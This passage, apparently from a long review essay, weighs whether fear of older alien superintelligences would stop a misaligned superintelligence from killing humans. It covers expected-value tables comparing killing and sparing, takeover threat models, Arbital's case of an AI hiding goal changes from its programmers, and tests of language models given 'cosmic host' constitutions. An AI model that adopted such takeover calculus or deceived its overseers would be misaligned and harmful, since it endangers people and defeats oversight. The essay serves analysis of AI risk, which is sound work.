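But then, Matolcsi argued, the aliens wouldn't need a simulation. They could show themselves, buy the humans for one star and add a second star as a bonus. He called this a "sale to local aliens". He expected the buyers to be guided more often by their own wishes than by any bargain with people like us, so humans might end up somewhere strange rather than pleasant. He still wanted successful humans to run simulations, because their offer might influence a new superintelligence that had found no friendly aliens within reach.

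## Is a small chance of punishment enough to deter?

Supporters of the cosmic-host argument can admit that every premise is doubtful and still expect a new superintelligence to spare humans. They reason that being destroyed by an older one would be so bad that even a remote chance of it should outweigh the little the newcomer could gain by killing humans. People wear seatbelts for a similar reason. This is the argument's best fallback, and it is partly right.

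### Destruction is a finite loss

*ASI Game Theory* gives the most extreme form of the fallback, claiming "infinite risk for minimal gain". But a newcomer destroyed by elders loses only the future it would otherwise have had, and limited cosmic resources make that loss finite, just as they make the gain finite. A newcomer that expected to own ten galaxies, for example, would lose ten galaxies. If it instead expected an infinitely valuable future, the gain from more resources might be infinite too, rather than minimal.

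An infinite loss would also make the newcomer's choice harder. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. A newcomer that spared humans would still face some chance of destruction, perhaps by an elder that attacks everyone. If destruction were infinitely bad, sparing and killing would therefore have the same expected value, minus infinity, even if one were a billion times more dangerous than the other. We could tell the newcomer to choose whichever option was less likely to end in destruction, but it would then have to kill humans if sparing them were even slightly riskier.

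Standard decision theory rules out infinite values by assuming continuity. Suppose a newcomer prefers a whole galaxy to the same galaxy minus one star, and prefers either to destruction. Continuity implies that, at some chance of destruction, it would be indifferent between giving up the star and taking the risk to keep the whole galaxy. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, all equally valuable to the newcomer, that chance is one in 100 billion. It should give up the star to avoid any greater risk, so the fallback can work without infinite values.

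### The right comparison

As before, *p* and *q* are the chances of punishment if the newcomer harms humans and if it spares them, and *L* is what it would lose. If *c* is the cost of sparing them, restraint pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

*L* includes only what the newcomer would still have to lose when the punishment arrived. A reader of *ASI Game Theory* made the related point that the result could be almost the reverse of what the post claims, depending on the shape of the newcomer's reward function.

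We can break *p* into three chances, each of which assumes the ones before it:

*p* = *P*(reach) × *P*(observe) × *P*(punish)

Here "reach" means that an elder can arrive in time and with enough force to destroy the newcomer.

Suppose the three chances are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which makes *p* one in 100,000. Suppose also that *q* is zero, that the newcomer would lose all of its hundred billion stars if punished, and that sparing humans would mean giving up one star. Killing humans then carries an expected loss of a million stars, so the newcomer does much better by sparing them. These numbers are invented, but all three chances could be considerably lower and the newcomer would still have reason to spare humans.

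### What would sparing humans cost?

Published guesses at the share of resources an AI would give up by sparing humans are about as low as the one in the example. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He expected that keeping the Earth liveable would delay its expansion by more like a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably take well below a billionth, and that keeping them only as uploads (computer emulations of scanned brains) might take about a trillionth. If the newcomer stands to lose everything, sparing humans breaks even when the net chance of punishment equals the fraction given up. Even the highest estimate from the discussion of simulations,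 one hundred-millionth, is a thousandth of the *p* in the example.

But an agent still needs a reason to make a small sacrifice. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't pay unless he got something he wanted in return. He also couldn't grant every such request, because he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them.

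Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely an AI is to care a little about humans, but his reasoning supports the same narrow point. If keeping humans alive takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival will matter more than the resources. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motives he lists are the AI's own preferences and what others would give it in return, not fear of punishment. After allowing for cases in which a small motive wouldn't be enough, he estimates a 70 per cent chance that such a motive would exist and prevent the AI's industrial expansion from killing most people. A reader who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

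Greenblatt's cases in which a small motive isn't enough apply equally to a small fear:

- The newcomer is impatient, so a month's delay matters far more to it than the resources lost.
- Several AIs are racing to expand, and one that stopped to protect humans would fall behind.
- The newcomer never gets round to it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, and a superintelligence might be too.

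Sparing people could also hinder the newcomer much more during the takeover itself. If avoiding mass killing reduced its chance of success by one in a thousand, that would matter a hundred times as much as the one-in-100,000 chance of punishment. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might sometimes help an AI, for instance by keeping human allies on its side, but he still expects the takeover to cause many deaths.

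### What if humans are dangerous?

The example so far leaves out the second motive for killing humans that Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is that they could be a threat. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that humans, if spared, would build a rival superintelligence that destroyed the newcomer. This is ten times the chance that elders would punish the newcomer for killing humans, so killing them becomes the better choice, even if keeping them alive took no resources.

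The newcomer could reduce the danger by guarding humans. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which would still take a tiny share of the newcomer's resources. Soares doubts that guarding humans would be easier than killing them, because they would be clever opponents trying to get round the guards.

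The table shows how these possibilities change the answer. Losses are in billionths of everything the newcomer could own, and all the chances are illustrative.

| What the newcomer takes into account | Expected loss if it kills humans | Expected loss if it spares them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for killing humans, and the cost of one star | 10,000 | 0.01 | Spare |
| The same, plus a one-in-10,000 chance of a rival | 10,000 | 100,000 | Kill |
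| The same, but guards reduce the chance of a rival to one in a billion | 10,000 | About 1 | Spare |
| The same guards, plus a two-in-100,000 chance that elders punish sparing humans | 10,000 | About 20,000 | Kill |

Giving up one star would affect a superintelligence's choice only if the dangers of sparing us and of not sparing us were almost exactly equal. Which danger is greater matters far more than how little the superintelligence would give up, so the argument that it would lose almost nothing by sparing us is much weaker than it sounds.

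Humans would probably be most dangerous to the newcomer just after its takeover, when it had few guards and only one planet. At that point, it might have had very little time to think about elders. Later, it could spread to other stars, where a rival built on Earth would struggle to catch up. But a steady one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster each year would still add up to about one in a thousand over a billion years, unless the newcomer eventually became strong enough to survive such a rival.

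### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The fallback resembles an argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal. He argued that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose only something finite if God doesn't. He concluded that we should believe, or try to, however unlikely God's existence seems.

The best-known reply is that there are many possible gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes Denis Diderot's remark that an imam could reason the same way. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates by suggesting that, for any number, there might be a god who prefers contemplating it to doing anything else. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's even more awkward possibility of a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

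A newcomer could imagine a similar variety of elders. Some might despise weakness, and see mercy towards a possible enemy as proof that the newcomer would make a poor ally. Others might object to delay, because stars are burning fuel that the elders want to save. Elders might also punish the newcomer for sparing humans, since a species that could build a rival to the newcomer could also build something that later threatened the elders. There is some reason to take this last possibility seriously, because it gives elders the same motive that Soares attributes to the newcomer.

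These possibilities don't simply cancel out. If there were a ten-in-a-million chance that elders would punish killing and a nine-in-a-million chance that they would punish sparing, the difference would be one in a million. That is still 100,000 times the loss of one star in the example. But if we swapped the two chances, the newcomer would have an equally strong reason to kill. Its decision could depend on a difference far too small for anyone to estimate with confidence.

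Pascal's defenders have tried to break the tie by arguing that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed choosing the most probable source of infinite reward. Jeff Jordan suggested dismissing outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than its rivals. The newcomer has no comparable tradition about elders, only stories and forum posts by humans, who would obviously benefit if it believed in elders that protect humans. Simplicity doesn't help much either, because "spare your makers" and "leave no rivals alive" are both simple rules.

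The newcomer would have to rely on the kinds of evidence discussed in the section on punishment. For example, it might think that elders are more likely to distrust killers than to distrust the merciful. That belief, not the size of the punishment, would give it some reason to spare humans.

### Keeping options open

If the newcomer can't tell which elders exist, perhaps it should avoid doing anything it can't undo. If it spares humans now, it can still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. The forum post *epistle to the successor*, which addresses a future AI, adds that a mind planning to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. It might discover a use for humans, or evidence about elders, that changes its decision.

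This is a good reason not to kill humans in a hurry, but waiting is valuable only if the newcomer might later learn of a reason to spare them. In the example, the chance that elders would punish the killing is one in 100,000. The test already includes that chance, and waiting doesn't increase it. Waiting also lets the newcomer stop providing for humans once it is satisfied that no such elder exists, so this reasoning may protect humans only temporarily.

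Waiting can also lead to permanent losses. If humans build a successful rival, the newcomer can't go back and stop them. If it expands more slowly for their sake, some galaxies will move out of reach forever. A cautious newcomer would have to compare these losses with human extinction, and couldn't just choose the option that looked less drastic.

The newcomer could also keep its options open without leaving humans free, by destroying their computers and confining them. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and upload them.

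The newcomer might even kill humans and recreate them later, as in the earlier discussion of faked evidence. According to *epistle to the successor*, this would probably take a lot of resources, and might take more than preserving the biosphere in the first place. Recreated humans would also be much less likely to trust the mind that had killed their predecessors, though this matters only if the newcomer wants their cooperation.

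### Minds that ignore tiny chances

So far the newcomer has multiplied every loss by its probability, however small. Many philosophers doubt that this is wise, partly because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal gives the promise only a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being true, but the expected gain is still 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

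In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This rule might not help humans. A newcomer that ignored chances below one in a thousand would ignore both the elders and the rival in our example. It would then consider only the one star it would give up by sparing humans, and would kill them to keep it. Ignoring small chances would protect humans only if the chance of a rival fell below the cut-off and the chance of punishment didn't.

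It is also unclear whether the newcomer should apply the cut-off to each kind of elder separately or to all of them together. The one-in-100,000 chance of punishment might come from a thousand different kinds of elder, each with a one-in-100-million chance of existing and punishing the killing. With a cut-off of one in a million, the newcomer would ignore the threat if it considered each kind separately, but not if it added their chances together.

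The numbers in the example aren't especially small by the standards of this debate. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses the temptation to ignore a probability of around 10⁻²⁰, which is a million billion times smaller than our *p*. But the post also argues that wearing seatbelts doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff, since we wear them to reduce an overall risk. The seatbelt comparison therefore supports the fallback less than it first appears to.

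Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to find a comfortable position on small chances of enormous losses. Suppose a mind faces a 50 per cent chance of losing one planet, and we repeatedly reduce the chance by 1 per cent of its current value while making the loss ten times as large. Each change seems to make things worse. After 1,000 changes, the chance is only about one in 46,000, but the loss is 10^1000 planets. If every change is for the worse, the mind must prefer the original risk to this remote one, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. If it denies that one of the changes is for the worse, it is timid, because a slightly lower chance matters more to it than a vastly greater loss. The only other option is to have circular preferences.

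The problem is less severe for a newcomer because there is a limit to what it could ever own, so it doesn't need a view about larger losses. If it could reach 10²² planets, 22 changes would put all of them at risk, and the chance of losing them would still be 40 per cent. But it still has to decide whether to accept a small, certain loss to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of losing everything.

Some decision theories leave the newcomer free to choose either way. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes using stochastic dominance, on which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of success, and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest version of our example, killing humans gives the newcomer a 99.999 per cent chance of keeping every star, while sparing them guarantees that it keeps almost every star, but not all of them. Taken on their own, neither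 option dominates the other, so the rule doesn't require the newcomer to spare humans.

A newcomer might also have modest goals and stop once it had enough. It would then have little reason to take the last of humanity's sunlight, or to worry about elders. Yudkowsky objects that such a mind might build a successor that wouldn't stop at enough, because this could be the easiest way to get what it wanted. Humanity's fate would then depend on how the successor compared the risks.

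The newcomer could change its goals so that threats no longer worked on it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an AI that makes giving in to blackmail extremely unpleasant for itself and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. They point out that such a change is useful only if others can at least partly observe it. An elder millions of light years away might not see the change in time and could punish the newcomer anyway.

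## What should people building AI do about it?

Writers who take the cosmic host seriously give AI developers conflicting advice. They have recommended both building a superintelligence that tries to please elders and stopping an AI from thinking about elders at all. They have also proposed sending messages to aliens and threatening any superintelligence that betrays its makers.

### Building a good cosmic citizen

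Bostrom wants a superintelligence that is modest, law-abiding and cooperative towards the host. He thinks we shouldn't just pick the way of sharing influence that seems fairest to us and have the superintelligence demand it. A host might give one vote to each person, civilisation or joule of usable energy, or give extra votes to civilisations that arrived earlier. If members of the host were fighting, a superintelligence that was a good citizen might help settle the conflict, although he warns that clumsy meddling could do harm or drag the superintelligence into the war.

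He also thinks the host might judge how a newcomer reaches its decisions, and adds that "Game theory may be morally suspect". A superintelligence that spared humans only because it feared punishment might not count as a good citizen.

According to Bostrom, the host may want us to build a superintelligence. If the host can't reach our region, it has little influence here, because humans don't know its norms, have little motivation to follow them and can do almost nothing beyond one planet. A superintelligence could do better on all three counts. One that fully shared the host's goals would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

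Builders might not need to solve the whole alignment problem to build an AI the host would accept. Bostrom suggests that it could be easier to give an AI goals it could satisfy with limited resources than to align it fully with what humans want. But such an AI might still kill everyone on Earth.

The main objection is that builders can't design an AI around norms that nobody can identify. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the norms, so builders might only have to make it willing to follow them. But they would still have to decide what the AI should do until it finds the norms, and what would count as finding them. Willingness to obey an unknown authority is also a security weakness, because anyone who convinced the AI that they spoke for the host could control it.

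Most of the traits Bostrom recommends, such as cooperativeness and modesty, would make a superintelligence better for humans even if the rest of the universe were empty. The cosmic host would give us a reason to design AI differently only where its preferences differ from ours, and those are the preferences we know least about.

### Would a host want us to hurry?

Bostrom considers three ways in which the date of the first superintelligence might matter to a host:

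| What a delay might affect | What the host might prefer | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| How long everyone has to wait | Mixed | Tentatively thinks this is comparatively unimportant |
| The chance that anyone ever builds a superintelligence | Sooner | Tentatively thinks this is important |
| The superintelligence's character | Could be either | Thinks this may be important, but finds the direction very unclear |

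A century is almost nothing on an astronomical timescale, but a host that cared about people alive today might care about decades. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7 per cent of those alive (Bostrom mistakenly gives 1.4 per cent). Bostrom also thinks the population of digital minds, adjusted for their sophistication, may be doubling roughly every year. A one-year pause just before superintelligence could therefore more than double the amount of digital life that came before it. In a simulation, a delay might save computing power if the simulators plan to stop on a fixed date, or use more if they are waiting for superintelligence to arrive.

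Bostrom thinks most delays would make it more likely that humans never build a superintelligence, because they might destroy themselves or get permanently stuck first. For example, a regime might use AI to censor dissent and detect disloyalty so effectively that nobody could ever remove it. But he allows that a race to build one could cause a ruinous war, in which case going slower would make superintelligence more likely.

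He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer a year ahead of its rivals stops to check its safety measures. The developer can't pause indefinitely, because its rivals will eventually catch up. In the other, world leaders ban everyone from running advanced AI models. That pause might never end, because opposition to AI could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could become more powerful.

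Bostrom is least sure how the timing of superintelligence would affect its character. A delay would give people more time to solve the alignment problem. But a superintelligence built sooner might have less spare computing power available, which could make its growth less explosive and easier to manage. He is also unsure whether a host would prefer an AI aligned with humans to an unaligned one.

Bostrom concludes only that a host would probably dislike delays that significantly raise the chance that we never build a superintelligence, other things being equal. If a delay didn't raise that chance much, the host might prefer us to solve alignment first, provided the result was friendly enough to the host. He says the paper doesn't try to weigh every relevant consideration.

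But delay may also affect the superintelligence's character. Suppose that hurrying gives us a 95 per cent chance of building a superintelligence, with a 50 per cent chance that it is a good cosmic citizen if we do, and that delay changes these figures to 90 and 70 per cent. A host that welcomed any superintelligence would want us to hurry, but one that wanted only good citizens would prefer the delay, which raises the chance of getting one from 47.5 to 63 per cent. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how delay affects character, the effect Bostrom finds hardest to judge.

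### Should an AI think about elders at all?

Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment, gives nearly the opposite advice. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends that an AI should not model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or simulators unless its builders are extremely confident that it is robust and shares their values. It lists four dangers:

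- The AI might simulate a hostile mind that escapes, as discussed earlier.
- It might blackmail itself, in effect. It could predict that a distant paper-clip maximiser will do something terrible unless it changes its own goals to favour paper clips and hides the change from its programmers.
- It might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulator controls the real causes of everything it observes.
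- It might create thinking beings inside its model of an alien civilisation and mistreat them, which Arbital calls mindcrime.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains the third danger. Suppose an AI's goal is to obey whoever is typing on its keyboard. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of this AI, each with a simulated keyboard. The AI might then decide that it is probably one of the copies and should obey the distant superintelligence, which controls its keyboard.

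Nelson's plan to protect humans by simulating hostile AIs relies on the same weakness. An AI willing to change its behaviour for simulators who want to save us may also change it for simulators who don't.

Arbital notes that we know of no task for which an AI with limited authority would have to think about distant superintelligences, so the first such AI could avoid the subject. This would be hard to arrange, because an AI that wondered why humans have never seen aliens would naturally come across the subject, and its builders would have to block a question it had good reason to ask. The danger doesn't arise for an AI that can't model a dangerous mind or consider the kinds of decision theory that link its choices to those of distant minds.

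A sceptical reader of the page replied that an AI with enough computing power for this to matter would already be thinking about its own thinking. The outcome would then depend on whether it could judge its own robustness, a problem its builders would need to solve anyway. The reader also worried that strange warnings would make people dismiss AI safety as crazy. Another commenter defended the advice by describing a powerful AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities. A smaller, hostile mind inside it could still be dangerous because it would not hold back.

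We could partly reconcile Arbital's position with Bostrom's by first building a limited AI that ignores older superintelligences, then letting a securely aligned successor study them. Bostrom considers leaving most decisions until civilisation is better informed, though he warns that cosmic norms might also apply to what we do now.

Arbital's advice is harder to reconcile with deterrence, because an AI that never thinks about elders can't be deterred by them. Deterrence is supposed to help when alignment has failed, which is also when, according to Arbital, thinking about elders is most dangerous. Developers who train AIs on appeals to future superintelligences, like the one in *ASI Game Theory*, may introduce those AIs to the subject they are supposed to avoid.

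### Warnings and threats

Some people have proposed broadcasting a warning that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. The message would tell aliens not to run code or build anything sent from Earth until they had checked who was in control here. It could also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well.

A misaligned AI might hope to spread by sending malicious instructions to other civilisations. If we had already broadcast a warning, nothing the AI sent later could overtake it, so the AI would have somewhat less to gain from taking over the Earth. It also couldn't be sure for a long time that nobody had listened to the warning. If we sent the warning to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, no reply could reach us for at least five million years.

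Our transmitters are probably too weak for distant aliens to hear a warning, and aliens close enough to hear it may already know about us. Supporters reply that the message is really for the AI, like shouting out of a window to make an attacker think the police might be nearby. But a superintelligence could calculate how far our signals would carry, so it might not be fooled. A warning could also make aliens distrust us if we later built an aligned superintelligence, and campaigning to send one could make AI safety look eccentric.

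*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* adds a threat to the message. Humans would share everything they know about alignment, and commit any aligned superintelligence they built to three rules:

1. Oppose any superintelligence that isn't aligned with its makers.
2. Oppose an aligned one too, if its makers knew about this commitment and didn't make the same one.
3. Cooperate with an aligned one whose makers did make the commitment, after checking its source code.

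The second rule is meant to stop civilisations from benefiting from the threat without helping to enforce it. Under the proposal, each superintelligence would follow its own makers' values rather than ours, because distant AIs wouldn't know our values and their makers would resent having them imposed.

Opposition could mean war, or creating huge amounts of whatever the other superintelligence most dislikes. The second option is alarming if that superintelligence is aligned, because its makers' suffering is one of the things it would most dislike. The proposal allows for gentler treatment of these civilisations, but it still threatens people who solved the alignment problem and wanted no part in a war.

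The proposal assumes that a superintelligence's resources grow with the cube of its age, and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. A superintelligence that met one twice its age would then have an eighth of the older one's resources and a one-in-nine chance of winning. But most of the older one's resources would be too far away to help at the frontier, as the two-sphere model showed, so the threat may be weaker than these odds suggest.

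The plan also needs a way to send the message. *Mitigating the damage* estimates that radio signals from Earth would stay legible for only a few hundred light years, and concedes that reaching further might require an aligned superintelligence. As a fallback, humans could make the commitment without announcing it. This would give a misaligned AI on Earth some evidence that other civilisations had thought of the same thing, but the evidence would be weak, especially as the AI might doubt that people would keep such a promise.

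### How language models respond

Developers could also try to directly teach an AI to respect the cosmic host. Some already train their models with a constitution, a document of principles for how the AI should behave. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* points out that Anthropic's constitution concentrated on human welfare and near-term harms and essentially ignored the host.

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tests what happens when a constitution does mention the host. The starting point was 37 clauses modelled on an early version of Anthropic's constitution. Six AI "delegates" then proposed amendments. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy and a representative of the cosmic host. Another step combined their amendments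 into two constitutions, one giving the host a 10 per cent chance of existing and the other 90 per cent.

The tests used 30 moral dilemmas that language models wrote, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. For each dilemma, a model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's presumed wishes. It answered without a constitution and then with one in its prompt, usually three times each way. The score was the change in how often it chose each answer.

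Google's Gemini models were the most responsive of the leading commercial models, and Gemini 3 Flash shifted further towards the host than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18 per cent of its answers without a constitution and 35 per cent with the 90 per cent version, a difference of about five dilemmas out of 30. With the 10 per cent version, it chose the host less often than with no constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly favoured reducing suffering, and the 90 per cent version made GPT-5.1 less likely to choose the host.

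Three of Anthropic's Claude models responded differently to the same 90 per cent constitution:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | 0 points | +3 points |

Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, but kept the idea of choosing a policy that similar minds everywhere could follow. With it, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 25 points more often than with no constitution, versus 17 points under the 90 per cent version. *ECL pilled models* takes this as evidence that Gemini was responding to the reasoning rather than just to talk of aliens. But the shorter constitution also left out a strict rule about preventing suffering, and that rule had pushed models away from the host in at least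 one dilemma. A better test would use a constitution of the same length and structure with scrambled reasoning. If Gemini's answers shifted just as far, the reasoning couldn't explain the change.

The project also tested the models on variations of Newcomb's problem. With the 90 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 points, even though the constitution had hardly made it more favourable to the host. A constitution can apparently change how a model reasons about linked choices without changing whose interests it puts first.

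Longer conversations were less orderly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, and the one instructed to be more sympathetic to the host had essentially given up by about the 24th turn. Two copies of Claude Opus 3 spent more than ten turns praising each other in mystical language before returning to technical matters. In a panel discussion using the 10 per cent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the document expressed much greater confidence in the host than it did, and in one run accused the other models of hallucinating when they quoted it correctly.

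### Why the results reveal little about a superintelligence

These tests don't measure deterrence, because the models were choosing what to value, with no older superintelligence threatening them and no resources to lose. The dilemmas also set cosmic-host reasoning against ordinary alignment, so choosing the host often meant putting human welfare second. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would spare humans, and might even be a sign that it wouldn't.

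The answers also depend heavily on how developers happened to train each model. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026, and the new model favoured the host less and humans more. If one update can change a model's attitude this much, we can't assume that a far more capable system will keep the same attitude. Extra reasoning also had no consistent effect, since it seemed to make Gemini more favourable to the host but made Alibaba's Qwen3 less so.

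Adding a constitution to a prompt is also much weaker than training a model on it. Even with training, a superintelligence might understand the document perfectly and still not care about it. A misaligned one could give whatever answers would reassure its makers. And since the dilemmas came from familiar kinds of fiction, a model may only be continuing the story.

### Relying on the argument

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes one of the most detailed cases that a misaligned superintelligence might spare us, but warns against relying on that case or treating it as a substitute for alignment work. The argument applies only if the superintelligence is clever enough to reason about distant observers and patient enough to act on that reasoning. Less capable AI could help people build dangerous weapons before such a superintelligence existed. The superintelligence might also worry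 that humans would side with a rival civilisation at first contact, which would give it a reason not to spare us.

Even if deterrence worked, it might leave humans with no political power and barely enough to live on while the superintelligence took everything else. Some people who prioritize preventing suffering might consider a very long future like that worse than extinction. Successful alignment would aim for a life that people wanted.

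Matolcsi's offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* was partly a reply to Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save us. But both that offer and the plan to punish misaligned superintelligences require somebody to solve alignment first, so neither reduces the need for alignment work.

Fear of elders could still be a useful backup, as long as it didn't make developers careless. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI takes over, and that it would then kill everyone unless fear of elders stopped it. If that fear stopped it in one takeover in 20, the chance of extinction would fall from 20 to 19 per cent. But if developers relied on that protection and took more risks, the benefit would disappear once the chance of a takeover rose to just over 21 per cent.
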